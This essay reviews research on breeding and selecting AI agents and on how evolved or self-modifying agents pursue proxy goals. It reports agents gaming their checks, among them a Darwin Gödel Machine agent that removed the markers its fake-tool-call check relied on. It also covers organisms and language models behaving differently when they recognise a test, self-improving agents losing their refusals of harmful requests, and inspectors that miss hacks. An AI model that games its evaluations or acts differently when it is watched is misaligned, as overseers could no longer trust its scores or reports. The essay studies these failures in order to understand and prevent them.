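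Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real reconfigurable chip and scored it on how well it distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the temperature and the chip had never varied during the search, and Thompson found that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When he disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because it had been using some electromagnetic effect between them.

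The case most like the test-recognising designs in the Bayesian example comes from Charles Ofria's work on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Ofria wanted to see how they adapt to a high mutation rate, so he had to stop them from simply replicating faster. His system paused at every mutation, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population stayed level for a while, then began to climb despite the test. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and went back to replicating quickly outside it.

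Ofria replaced the fixed test inputs with random ones, drawn from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the tasks that speed up replication only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then benefit from the task in the main population. Testing each mutant ten times would have caught nearly all organisms like this, but one that performed the task 5% of the time would still have passed all ten tests about 60% of the time. Ofria eventually tracked replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleted any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

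Lehman and colleagues describe these organisms as "playing dead", although they had no concept of a test. The two environments supplied different inputs, and organisms that responded to the difference left more copies. A breeding programme could therefore produce agents that behave well only during tests long before it produced agents able to plan a deception.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. The organisers asked digital-evolution mailing lists for anecdotes and chose from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the searches in which nothing odd happened. The collection also leaves out cases that no one noticed. Most of the reported cases were found because a score looked too good or a design looked too simple, and an agent with a proxy goal may show neither sign.

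### A simulation of beliefs under selection

In a simulation, the experimenter can set the gap between test scores and real worth in advance and see what selection does with it. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, represents each AI model as a bundle of beliefs. Every belief has a test score *a*, which says how good it looks to evaluators, and a true value *v*, which says how much good or harm it does in the world. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness *F* is the average test score of the activated beliefs. True value plays no part in selection. The chance that model *i* becomes the parent of a given member of the next generation is

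$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}}$$

where β is the strength of selection. If one model's fitness is 0.1 higher than another's, it leaves about 1.1 times as many copies when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as many when β is 15.

In the simplest version, *a* and *v* follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation ρ. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well and does harm (*a* > 0 and *v* < 0). Before any selection, the expected share of such beliefs is

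$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

Half of all beliefs have a positive test score. By a standard result for normal variables, a share of 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π have both a positive test score and a positive true value, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The other beliefs with positive scores are deceptive. If the test is unrelated to true value, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive. At ρ = 0.8, which would be a good test by most standards, the share is still about 10%, or one in five of the beliefs that score well. At ρ = 0.99, it is about 2%.

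Eicher first ran the simulation without mutation, so that children were exact copies and selection could only choose among the bundles present at the start. The share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25% to about 35% when the correlation ρ was 0, and fell to zero when ρ was 1. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, mean true value went from −0.03 to 0.40, but the average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told the harmless population from the one in which a third of the beliefs did harm. Stronger selection mostly brought the population to the same outcome sooner.

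Another version draws beliefs from three clusters, one beneficial and well-scoring, one close to neutral, and one harmful and well-scoring. The harmful cluster supplied 10% of the starting beliefs, and 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, which Eicher finds troubling. These figures aren't evidence that selection tripled the deceptive share, because a belief from any cluster counts as deceptive if it has a positive score and a negative value. Beliefs in the neutral cluster have an average value of only 0.1, so many of them probably fall below zero, and the deceptive share was probably well above 10% before selection began.

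Mutation swaps some of a child's beliefs for others from the full pool, which gives selection new variants to act on. At β = 15, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not rise with it. With mutation on, true value was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection, and this difference is small enough that it may be noise.

Eicher then tried two remedies. In one, the evaluators keep replacing questions with new ones, aimed for instance at beliefs that are common among successful models. Used alone, this lowered true value by 0.060. In the other, the evaluators gradually get better at recognising value, so that ρ rises during the run. This cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the test score. With both remedies and mutation together, true value rose by 0.122 and the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, while the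 test score stayed about the same. (The paper's conclusion says that the score improved too, but the measured change was −0.006.)

The combination makes sense, because a better test achieves little unless the population has better beliefs to switch to, which mutation supplies. But Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the changing questions may have contributed nothing. The simulation also raises ρ by assumption, whereas a real team would have to discover how to raise it. Its beliefs are fixed numbers that, unlike Ofria's organisms, can't respond to being tested.

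### Evolved coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of self-editing coding agents, provides some of the best evidence on whether evolved skill carries over to new conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Much of the seven-point gap between the final scores could be luck, because a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points and the reported agent was the best of about 80.

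The agents also did better than the starting agent on benchmarks that were not used to select them. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. Selection on Polyglot produced a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The SWE-bench agent kept its advantage when the language model was changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% against 19.0% for the starting agent. So the search had found improvements that were useful beyond the original test conditions, such as a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and picking the best.

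A side experiment gave a worse result. The language model inside the agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool, for example reporting that all tests had passed when none had run. Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents that didn't do this. The agents' code put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. An agent lost points if the markers also appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating tool use. The maximum score, 2.0, was for an agent that always used real tools and never imitated them.

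After 150 rounds, the archive contained an agent with a score of 1.67, which had made real progress by detecting and removing fake tool calls. Another agent had reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the check looked for, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone, so the check missed the fake tool calls the model was still making. Selection by score would favor this agent over the first. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by the company that built the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory, says that they caught the problem because the archive keeps a traceable record of every change. Two modifications are easy to review, but an agent with hundreds of ancestors, each of which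 had changed a few hundred lines, would take more work.

People who evolve programs rather than agents have the same trouble. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model mutates code and an evaluator scores it. One user found that a program had defined a new type of list in which "length" meant something else. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) concerns programs that decide which entries a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator didn't check that programs stayed within the limit, and the search found one that exploited this. The researchers added the check and reran the test. Later, they had to discard another high-scoring program because it had altered code it was not supposed to touch.

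### Safety loss in agents that change themselves

These are failures at the task the score was meant to measure. An agent can also do its task properly and get worse at something nobody scored. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this in several kinds of self-modifying agents.

The researchers' closest match to selection by score was an experiment with AFlow, a program that searches over workflows, the sequences of steps in which an agent calls its language model. AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow on ordinary programming exercises. The researchers then gave the original and improved workflows a separate set of requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the original to 5.6% with the improved workflow, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

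The improved workflow generated three answers and chose the best, a sensible and apparently harmless way to do programming exercises. When given a harmful request, it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. In one case it rejected a program that only printed messages simulating an attack and chose one that actually communicated with an attacker's server. No exercise in the search involved a harmful request, so the search did not penalize workflows for handling such requests badly.

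Other agents in the study learned from experience rather than through selection among a population of designs. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after building up notes over three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and from round 60 onwards gave refunds far too freely. A check after the first 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong. This agent changed suddenly, whereas models that retrained on data they had generated themselves became less safe gradually.

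Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies that worked only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's answer-choosing step reduced the share of requests that produced harmful code from 83.1% to 77.5%, still far above its original level.

Two studies from 2026 examine what such agents carry from one task to another. In one, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), personal-assistant agents updated their own instructions, memory or tools during everyday tasks. The researchers then froze the agents and tested how they handled private data and permissions. One agent, for example, had written itself a tool that made removing sensitive details optional. The agents that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while identical agents that had not done so failed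 none. This contrast overstates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agents passed and the changed ones failed. Across all the tests tried during the search, the changed agents failed 32% and the unchanged agents 24%. Even this comparison is biased against the changed agents, because the search repeatedly revised tests to make them fail.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through a mixture of harmless and deliberately malicious tasks and saved what they learned as reusable skills. For example, a user might ask an agent to set up a project so that it sends files containing passwords to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. The researchers then wiped everything except the skill library and gave the agent harmless tasks. Harmful behaviour recurred in 15 of 21 combinations of agent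 and learning method. Checking each skill when an agent saved it and again when the agent reused it reduced harmful behaviour in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%.

These results show that agents' scores on useful work can rise while their behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Das and colleagues' agents completed more tasks after updating themselves (47% against 36%). Zhang and colleagues' self-editing agents might have deteriorated in the same way without any coding score revealing it. None of these results shows that an agent's values changed, unless "values" means only stable dispositions.

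### Language models that recognise tests

Ofria's organisms needed a fixed input to tell the test from the main environment. Language models can use much subtler cues, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or a file with "test" in its name. The evidence for this comes from models trained by gradient methods, not evolved ones. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues report that models can often recognize an evaluation. Eicher takes such awareness as a sign of how much a model under selection stands to gain from looking aligned when checked.

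Models that recognise a test do not always behave better on it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) measured how often leading coding models try to game the scoring of programming tasks. Nearly every model tried, although the researchers had hardened the environment against it, and some continued after realising they were in a sandboxed benchmark. Such a model might behave better or worse with a real customer's code, so its test results are a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

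Ofria's organisms had to evolve the ability to recognise tests, but a breeding programme could start from a language model that already has it. A single mutation could then make the agent careful when it recognises a test, and selection would favour that mutation whenever carefulness raised the score. If a language model writes the mutations, the change might be one line in a prompt.

Training can improve behaviour on one kind of test without improving it elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models in several ways to behave better in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model on a rather different task, advising people on their ethical dilemmas, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Although the study didn't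 use selection, a fitness function built from cases resembling the final test would run the same risk, and only a separate audit would reveal it.

### Held-out environments

In the *Hyperagents* experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested agents in held-out environments. For paper reviewing, the agents practised on one set of papers, a second set determined which agents became parents, and a third was used only for the final evaluation. For robotics, agents in the search wrote reward functions that taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. In the final test, they instead had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping, so a memorised reward function for walking would not help. The evolved agents scored 0.372 on this test, and the starting agent scored 0.060.

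That is good evidence of general skill at writing reward functions. Zhang and colleagues note that hidden tests prevent leaks but do not stop agents from gaming the tasks used in the search. Hidden tests can, however, reveal the gaming afterwards. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it by giving coding agents one set of tests to work with, keeping another set back, and comparing the two scores.

A held-out environment helps only if it changes a condition that the agent's behaviour depends on. If the neighbours are still by the white wall, testing an agent in new rooms would not reveal that it seeks white rather than its neighbours. Similarly, Thompson could have tested his circuit on any number of new signals without learning that it depended on temperature.

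A held-out test also loses its independence once its results affect which designs survive, partly because selection favors designs that got lucky. Suppose a search produces ten finalists, each of which behaves properly in exactly 70% of all situations. If the team tests one of them in 100 held-out situations, its score will probably be within about five points of 70%, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the team instead tests all ten and keeps the best, the winner will score about 77% on average, assuming the finalists' luck is independent. With 100 finalists, it will score about 81%. In 100 fresh situations, the winner would still score only about 70%.

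If the winner then becomes a parent, luck is no longer the only problem, because the held-out situations have become selection environments. The winner's descendants inherit whatever helped it in those 100 situations, including features that help nowhere else, and further rounds of selection build on those features.

Information from held-out tests can also reach the search through people. If a team reads the held-out failures, rewrites its fitness function and restarts the search, those failures influence which designs survive, even if the selection program never had access to them. The correction is often worth making, because leaving a known fault in place is usually worse than losing the use of a test. But the team then needs a new test, preferably written by someone who has not seen the old one.

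### Noise and varied conditions

Another remedy is to vary the accidental features of the test, so that designs which depend on them score badly during the search itself. The roboticist Nick Jakobi developed this idea in the 1990s and called it minimal simulation. His simulations modelled only the few features of the world that a robot needed for its task. Everything else in the simulator was an artefact of the programming, and Jakobi varied these artefacts at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relied on an artefact would do well in one trial and badly in another, so selection removed it. He also slightly varied the features that did matter, to allow for errors in the model. Controllers evolved in this way worked on real robots.

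Shuffling the food and poison applied the same principle on a small scale. Thompson could have varied the temperature and used several chips. For the food-sharing robots, the team would move the hungry neighbours, repaint the walls and change the lighting between trials.

The method requires someone to decide which features are accidental, which is easier for a simulated robot than for a language model. A designer can list the parts of a physics simulator, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a written scenario differs from a real request. Noise also would not reliably have prevented the problem with Feldt's aircraft, since slightly different weights and speeds could still have produced a force too large to store. Noise also makes each score less certain, so a team needs more trials per design to distinguish good designs from lucky ones.

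Varying the test conditions cannot remove a proxy that is reliable in every condition the team thinks of varying, as the sound of idling motors might be. Hiding the test also has limits. In Ofria's second test, random inputs stopped the organisms from recognising that they were being tested, but they evolved to vary their behaviour at random, so they still passed some of the time.

### Tests that change during the search

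A team can also revise its tests as it learns how designs pass them. Everyone who evolves programs does this to some extent, but the results haven't been very encouraging. AlphaEvolve's developers gave their list of common ways to game an evaluator to a critique agent, which reviews each experiment before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the agent was good at catching the known tricks, but that new ones still commonly emerged during the search.

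It helps to catch programs with inflated scores early. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one such program can become the parent of much of the population, after which the rest of the search is wasted. In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate agent reads the code of every candidate that passes evaluation, and any candidate it flags as a hack cannot become a parent.

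When an inspector screens out hacks during selection, it becomes part of the fitness function, so the hacks that survive are the ones it misses. *SpecBench* cites a benchmark on which GPT-5.2, a strong model at the start of 2026, recognised 63% of gamed solutions. If an inspector caught each hack with that probability, independently of the others, and a search produced ten hacks that outscored every honest design, the chance that at least one got through would be about 99%. With a 99% detection rate, the chance would be about 10%. Inspectors have improved since early 2026, but the models that write the mutations have improved too.

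Tests that change work better when the changes add new information about what the designers want. Eicher's simulation is consistent with this, since replacing questions did not help on its own but better evaluators did. Ofria's last fix also added information, because he measured what the organisms did in the main environment instead of inferring it. That is harmless with digital organisms, but a team breeding capable agents would have to release them before it could take the same measurement, which again raises Bostrom's objection that a bad candidate can act before anyone rejects it.

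## Why do evolved agents pursue goals other than the one selected for?

In the white-wall example, the robot got the wrong goal because every test put the hungry neighbours in the same place, and moving them would have exposed the mistake. Varied tests don't prevent all proxy goals, because an agent that cares about a proxy can score higher than one that cares about fitness itself in every environment the team uses. Selection then favours the proxy even if the fitness function is correct.

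### Why fitness is hard to learn from

The fitness function runs outside the agent, often over a whole lifetime, and the agent may never see the result. This matters most for agents that learn by trial and error while they are alive. Suppose that delivering food takes five steps in the right order, with five actions to choose from at each step. An agent that gets an internal reward only for a delivery will need about 3,125 attempts to make its first one by chance. An agent that also gets a reward for each correct step can learn the steps one at a time, in about 25 attempts. The second agent has four goals that its designers did not specify, but in a short life it will deliver far more food.

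Proxies can also make up for an agent's mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model an agent that decides once whether to accept an option, such as eating some food it has found. It succeeds (by surviving to reproduce, say) with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it refuses. The agent doesn't know either probability and has to estimate both from noisy signals. It gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of *y* from the act of eating, so it eats whenever

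$$y + \delta > 0$$

where δ is its estimate of the true difference Δ = *p* − *q*. Selection favours whichever *y* produces the most successes. Raising *y* slightly changes only those decisions where δ is very close to −*y*, and it helps as long as eating is a good idea in those cases on average. At the best value of *y*, it no longer makes any difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

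If the agent's estimates are correct on average, the best *y* is 0, so the best agent cares only about success. If the agent always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.1, the best *y* is 0.1. Samuelson and Swinkels show that, apart from some coincidental cases, valuing outcomes alone is best only for an agent that processes its information flawlessly.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection adjusts tastes rather than correcting the estimates because a slightly stronger taste for carrots is a small mutation, whereas built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a great many mutations.

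Selection adjusts the value of *y* to the errors the agent makes during selection, and that value stays the same if the agent later gets better information. With perfect estimates, the agent in the example would eat even when eating lowered its chance of success by up to ten percentage points. So making an agent more capable after selection can turn a useful proxy into a bias.

### The optimal reward function

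A more general version of this argument comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, who asked which internal reward an agent should have if the aim is to maximise its fitness. Their framework has four parts:

- an agent *A* that learns from rewards during its life;
- a set *R<sub>A</sub>* of reward functions that the agent could have;
- a distribution *P* over the environments it might be born into;
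- a fitness function *F*, which scores the agent's whole history *h* in its environment.

The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness:

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

In each life, an agent with reward function *r* lives and learns in an environment *E* drawn from *P*, and its history receives a score. The chosen *r* is the one with the best average score over many lives.

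One reward function in *R<sub>A</sub>* rewards the agent for each gain in fitness, for example with one unit per meal if fitness counts meals. The optimal reward function does at least as well as this one, which is among the candidates. Whenever another candidate does strictly better, selection on fitness will favour agents that value something other than fitness.

An agent would do perfectly well with the fitness-based reward alone if it had unlimited time, an unchanging environment, and senses good enough to learn the best possible behaviour. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the framework by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, argues that the extra rewards mainly compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or poor senses.

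### Hungry and thirsty agents

Singh and colleagues tested this in a 6 by 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner always has food and another always has water, but which corners these are differs between environments. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating satisfies its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step.

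Each agent lived for 75,000 steps and learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action leads to. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

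A hungry agent with this reward function loses an extra 0.04 on every step that it is also thirsty. Fitness-based functions, by definition, have no such penalty. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of about 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents avoided thirst but spent too little time eating.

The bottom row of the table oddly rewards the agent more for being thirsty after a meal. Singh and colleagues set those cases aside because they rarely occur. The reward in that row probably had little effect on fitness, so almost any value could have been selected. Someone who took this reward function as a description of what the agent was selected for would be misled.

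The researchers evaluated every function on a coarse grid of values and compared the results, rather than running an evolutionary search. The experiment therefore shows which rewards selection would favour, but not that an evolutionary search would find them.

### What the thirst penalty does in a changed world

If thirst no longer prevented eating, drinking would be pointless, but the agent would still have its inherited penalty. This would do little lasting harm if food remained unlimited. An agent that had learned the old routine would keep walking to the water until it discovered through a random action that it could eat while thirsty. It could then stand at the food and eat on every step, so it would never be hungry and would avoid the penalty, which applies only when it is hungry.

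The penalty matters once food is scarce. Suppose food appears at its corner with probability *f* on each step and vanishes if nothing eats it at once. An agent that waits there without drinking earns, on average,

$$1.0f - 0.05(1-f) = 1.05f - 0.05$$

per step. An agent that waits at the water and never gets thirsty earns −0.01 per step. The water is the better place, by the agent's own reward, whenever *f* is below 0.04/1.05, which is about one meal every 26 steps. If food appeared every 30 steps, an agent that had learned to maximise its reward would stay by the water and miss about 2,500 meals in a lifetime. Its fitness would be zero. An agent with a fitness-based reward would wait by the food.

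### Boxes and worms

In the 2009 paper's second experiment, food is inside two boxes. When the agent opens a box, it is half open for one step, and the agent has to eat on the next step or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. In one condition, agents live for 10,000 steps and the boxes hold food throughout, while in the other, agents live for 20,000 steps and there is no food in the first half.

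Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions. In both conditions, the best one gave a higher reward for a half-open box than for a closed one, even if the agent stayed hungry. In the delayed condition, agents with this reward spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which did nothing for their fitness at the time. When the food arrived, they had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and they began eating at close to their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then. They also tended to stay by one box until it closed, whereas the first group ran between the two boxes and ate more.

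Someone who watched only the first half of such a life might conclude that the agent likes boxes and has no interest in food. That would be partly right, because the agent has a reward for opening boxes and would keep opening them if the food never came.

The longer treatment adds an experiment where the proxy almost takes over. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can't see until it reaches it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans ahead using a learned model of its world, but the model has no memory of where it has just looked. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

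| Reward | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- |
| Fitness-based (eating only) | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating usually found one worm and then got stuck, because its model kept predicting food in a place where there had been food before. It did far worse than a bird that was rewarded for nothing. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to novelty, measured by how long it had been since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The novelty reward kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor.

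If worms always reappeared in the same place, the bird could stand there and eat. This would give a reward of 0.147 per step, because repeating one action earns no novelty reward. Touring all three corridors takes at least 16 steps and would give about 0.93 per step, so the bird would keep touring and miss most of the worms.

### Simulations in which rewards are inherited

The experiments so far compared reward functions researchers had listed in advance. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), agents inherit their rewards from a parent with random changes, and there is no explicit fitness function. The agents live in a shared two-dimensional world, gain energy from food and spend it by moving. Those with more energy live longer and have more offspring. A newborn inherits the reward weights but none of its parent's learned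 behaviour, so it has to learn from scratch.

After 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was almost always positive in all five runs. The weight on movement varied between runs. Three produced a slight dislike of effort, which saves energy, and two produced a strong liking for it. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this liking may help newborns by making them explore before they have eaten anything, though it wastes energy in adults.

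When a poisonous food that drains energy was added, the agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it. They survived because they had a larger reward for normal food, which was also more plentiful. Selection reliably shaped the reward that mattered most and left the others to vary widely. Where food was very easy to find, selection barely shaped even the food reward. In a breeding programme, the most reliable values should likewise be those that made a large difference to the score.

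The follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), has a clearer example of a harmful proxy. Its agents had a heritable reward for seeing particular things nearby. One world contained fixed pitfalls. An agent lost 10 units of energy each time it hit one, and gained 1 from a piece of food. Kanagawa and Doya expected that a fear of pitfalls might evolve. Instead, a liking for them evolved in all five of the runs they report (they left out two others in which the agents died out). This was probably because food tended to collect around the pitfalls, which made approaching them worth the danger. If the food were somewhere else, the same agents would still have an inherited reason to approach the pitfalls.

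With predators instead of pitfalls, five runs with identical settings produced different values. In some runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which works like fear. In two others, most prey evolved a positive one, together with a strong reward for being near other prey. Prey seem able to survive with either set of rewards, since both also appeared among relatives within single runs. Most predators with large mouths evolved a negative reward for eating, which Kanagawa and Doya suggest may have stopped them from wiping out their prey. A team that checked the values from one run would learn rather little about the values the next run would produce.

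*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) examines whether rewards can recover after the world changes. Its simulated creatures, called Ents, eat, reproduce and collect coins. The coins are useless, but Bailey gave the Ents a reward of 0.3 for each one, comparable to the reward for eating. This did no measurable harm when up to 30 coins arrived every ten seconds. When 50 or more arrived, every population died out because the Ents spent too much time collecting them.

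Bailey then raised the supply gradually. All 80 populations with a fixed coin reward collapsed, including those whose bodies could evolve and those that kept learning. Learning helped populations last about 50% longer but didn't prevent collapse, because the agents were still learning to collect coins. When mothers could pass on altered rewards but bodies couldn't evolve, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the coin reward fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

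These alterations depended on the mother's experience rather than on random mutation. If she received more of some kind of reward than she expected by her age, her offspring inherited a stronger version of it, and if she received less, a weaker one. Mothers who collected fewer coins tended to have more offspring, so the population lost interest in coins. This form of inheritance did not always keep populations alive. When bodies could evolve as well, 9 of 12 populations survived the slower of two increases in the coin supply, but none of 12 survived the faster one. When the objects were strongly poisonous and the supply rose quickly, all 12 populations died before their rewards could change enough.

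The same flexibility makes verification harder. When the coins instead supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for collecting them rose from 0.3 to its maximum of 1, and the reward for ordinary food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. Someone who carefully examined the first generation would have learned little about the later ones.

Some current work searches for reward functions directly. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use language models to write a population of reward programs, train an agent on each one, and then score every agent on every program. A reward program survives only if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than all the other agents and than random behaviour. Some programs can fail this check because an agent trained on a different reward sometimes scores higher. The resulting agents are varied and useful. On ten card-handling tasks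 not used in the search, a controller that chose among them did better after 10,000 practice episodes than agents trained from scratch did after 20,000. But reward programs survive by being learnable and distinctive, whether or not anyone would want an agent to pursue them, so a team that wanted to breed for good values would have to add a requirement that the rewards be desirable.

### The objective of the search and the objective of its product

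Hubinger and colleagues have general terms for the two objectives in these experiments. The process that searches for designs is the base optimizer, and the standard it selects by is the base objective. If the search produces a system that itself searches for good options, that system is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses is its mesa-objective. (They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".) In the worm experiment, the base objective is worms eaten and the mesa-objective is mostly novelty.

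The worm-hunting bird is unusually simple in that its designers built in a reward function and a planner that uses it. Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned with systems in which a search has produced a planner and an objective that nobody specified. They call such a system pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in all the situations it may meet later. They warn that it may remain competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong objective.

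The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They did this much less when even a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place. This is the white-wall problem in a trained network, and the same remedy works, but only if someone thinks to vary the coin's position.

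CoinRun is an old result about small agents trained by gradient methods, but newer experiments show similar failures. For example, Brennan and colleagues' small networks mostly broke their rule of conduct once the task became valuable enough. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on test-like cases, but the models did not improve in separate audits. This is weaker evidence about goals, since a language model can fail to generalise without having any particular alternative goal.

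One premise of the argument about proxies is also weaker for agents built on language models. They may understand from the start how the scoring works, so they have less need of extra rewards to guide them towards a high score. This removes some of the pressure towards crude proxies without adding any towards the intended goal. An agent that understands the scoring could also do well by valuing the score itself, or by valuing something unrelated and treating the score as a means to it, as Mallen and Shlegeris's reward-seekers and deployment-seekers do.

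### When a proxy is harmless

Bailey's coins show that the same proxy can be harmless in one environment and fatal in another. The reward was 0.3 per coin with both 30 and 50 coins, but the number of coins changed how much of an Ent's life they could take up.

An agent with a proxy goal chooses the option that scores highest on the proxy. This is harmless as long as that option is also good enough by the intended goal. The proxy can otherwise differ from the goal, and can rank the bad options in any order. The thirsty agent's penalty was useful as long as going to the water also led it to its next meal.

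New options can therefore make an old proxy dangerous even if nothing else changes. Suppose the food-sharing robot has a reward for seeing food next to a neighbour. If it can only push food around, it will probably feed its neighbours. If the team later gives it an arm, it could get the same reward by pinning a neighbour against a pile of food. More capable agents find more options, so a proxy that was safe in a weak agent needs testing again in a stronger one.

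A mistaken proxy also does less damage if something corrects it in time. In Bailey's simulation, selection corrected it, because Ents that collected too many coins left fewer offspring. This is tolerable in a simulation, but a team couldn't rely on it for agents doing real work, because the correction would come only after the harm. Selection would also push the agents towards whatever helped them survive, which might not be what the team wanted.

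There is one kind of extra reward that doesn't alter the goal at all. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 and called it a shaping reward. The designer assigns a number Φ to every situation, higher for more promising ones. Moving from situation *s* to situation *s′* then earns the agent an extra

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the factor, slightly below 1, by which the agent discounts later rewards. An agent that gains a bonus by reaching the water loses it again by becoming thirsty. Over a long life the discounted extras add up to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting situation, whatever the agent does in between. The best behaviour is therefore the same with or without them, but the agent gets earlier hints about how to find it. A team could restrict its search to rewards of this form, and the agent would then have no lasting taste for water.

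The restriction would sometimes reduce performance a lot. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping can't help an agent whose limitations prevent the best behaviour. The bird that got stuck was already following the best plan its model could produce, and a shaping reward would not have changed that plan. It needed either a lasting preference for novelty or a better model. A memory of which corridors it had just searched would probably have removed most of the need for the proxy.

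## Does human evolution show that selection can produce good values?

Some proxy goals are good. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and the drives it produced in people include love for their children, loyalty to friends and sympathy for strangers. Supporters of breeding artificial agents can therefore cite human evolution as a case where selection rewarded only reproduction and still produced beings who care for one another.

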